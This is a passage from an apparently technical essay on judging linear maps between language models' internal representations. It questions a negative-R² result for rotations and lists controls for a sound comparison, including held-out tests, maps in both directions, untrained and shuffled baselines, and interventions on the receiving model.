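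Rotations did worse than randomly shuffled data, with an average R² of −0.56 on TruthfulQA and −1.29 on GSM8K. Armstrong and colleagues take this to mean that a rotation can't align these models. However, a rotation can't shrink its poor predictions, which lowers its R². A rotation with a negative R² might therefore still match sentences correctly, as the rotations between the monolingual models did.

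### What a sound comparison reports

A few checks would catch most of these problems:

- Test the map on held-out inputs of the same kind, and separately on inputs of a new kind. Gorbett and Jana did this with models that represent whole texts as vectors. They fitted maps on Wikipedia articles and film reviews and then used the receiver's classifiers on translated vectors. Accuracy was 71–86% for sorting news stories by topic, compared with 92–93% for the receiver's own vectors. For sorting questions by type, it was only 58–66%, compared with 95–97%.
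- Fit and test a map in each direction. If Gorbett and Jana had tested only Qwen into Llama, they would have missed the complete failure of the reverse map at the second-to-last block.
- Repeat the comparison with an untrained source network. Random weights can preserve a lot of information about the input, and a linear map may be able to use it. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring how much a stitch learns by itself in this way.
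- Shuffle the inputs of one network before fitting, to see what chance alone produces. This can't replace the untrained network. Shuffling destroys any link between the source's activations and the right answers, so it won't reveal a stitch that uses such a link to solve the task by itself.
- Intervene on the receiver, and check that its behaviour changes in the way the source's content predicts. Zhou and colleagues' experiment is a good model because it includes a ceiling, random activations and untranslated activations. The test should also count the right answers that the intervention spoils.
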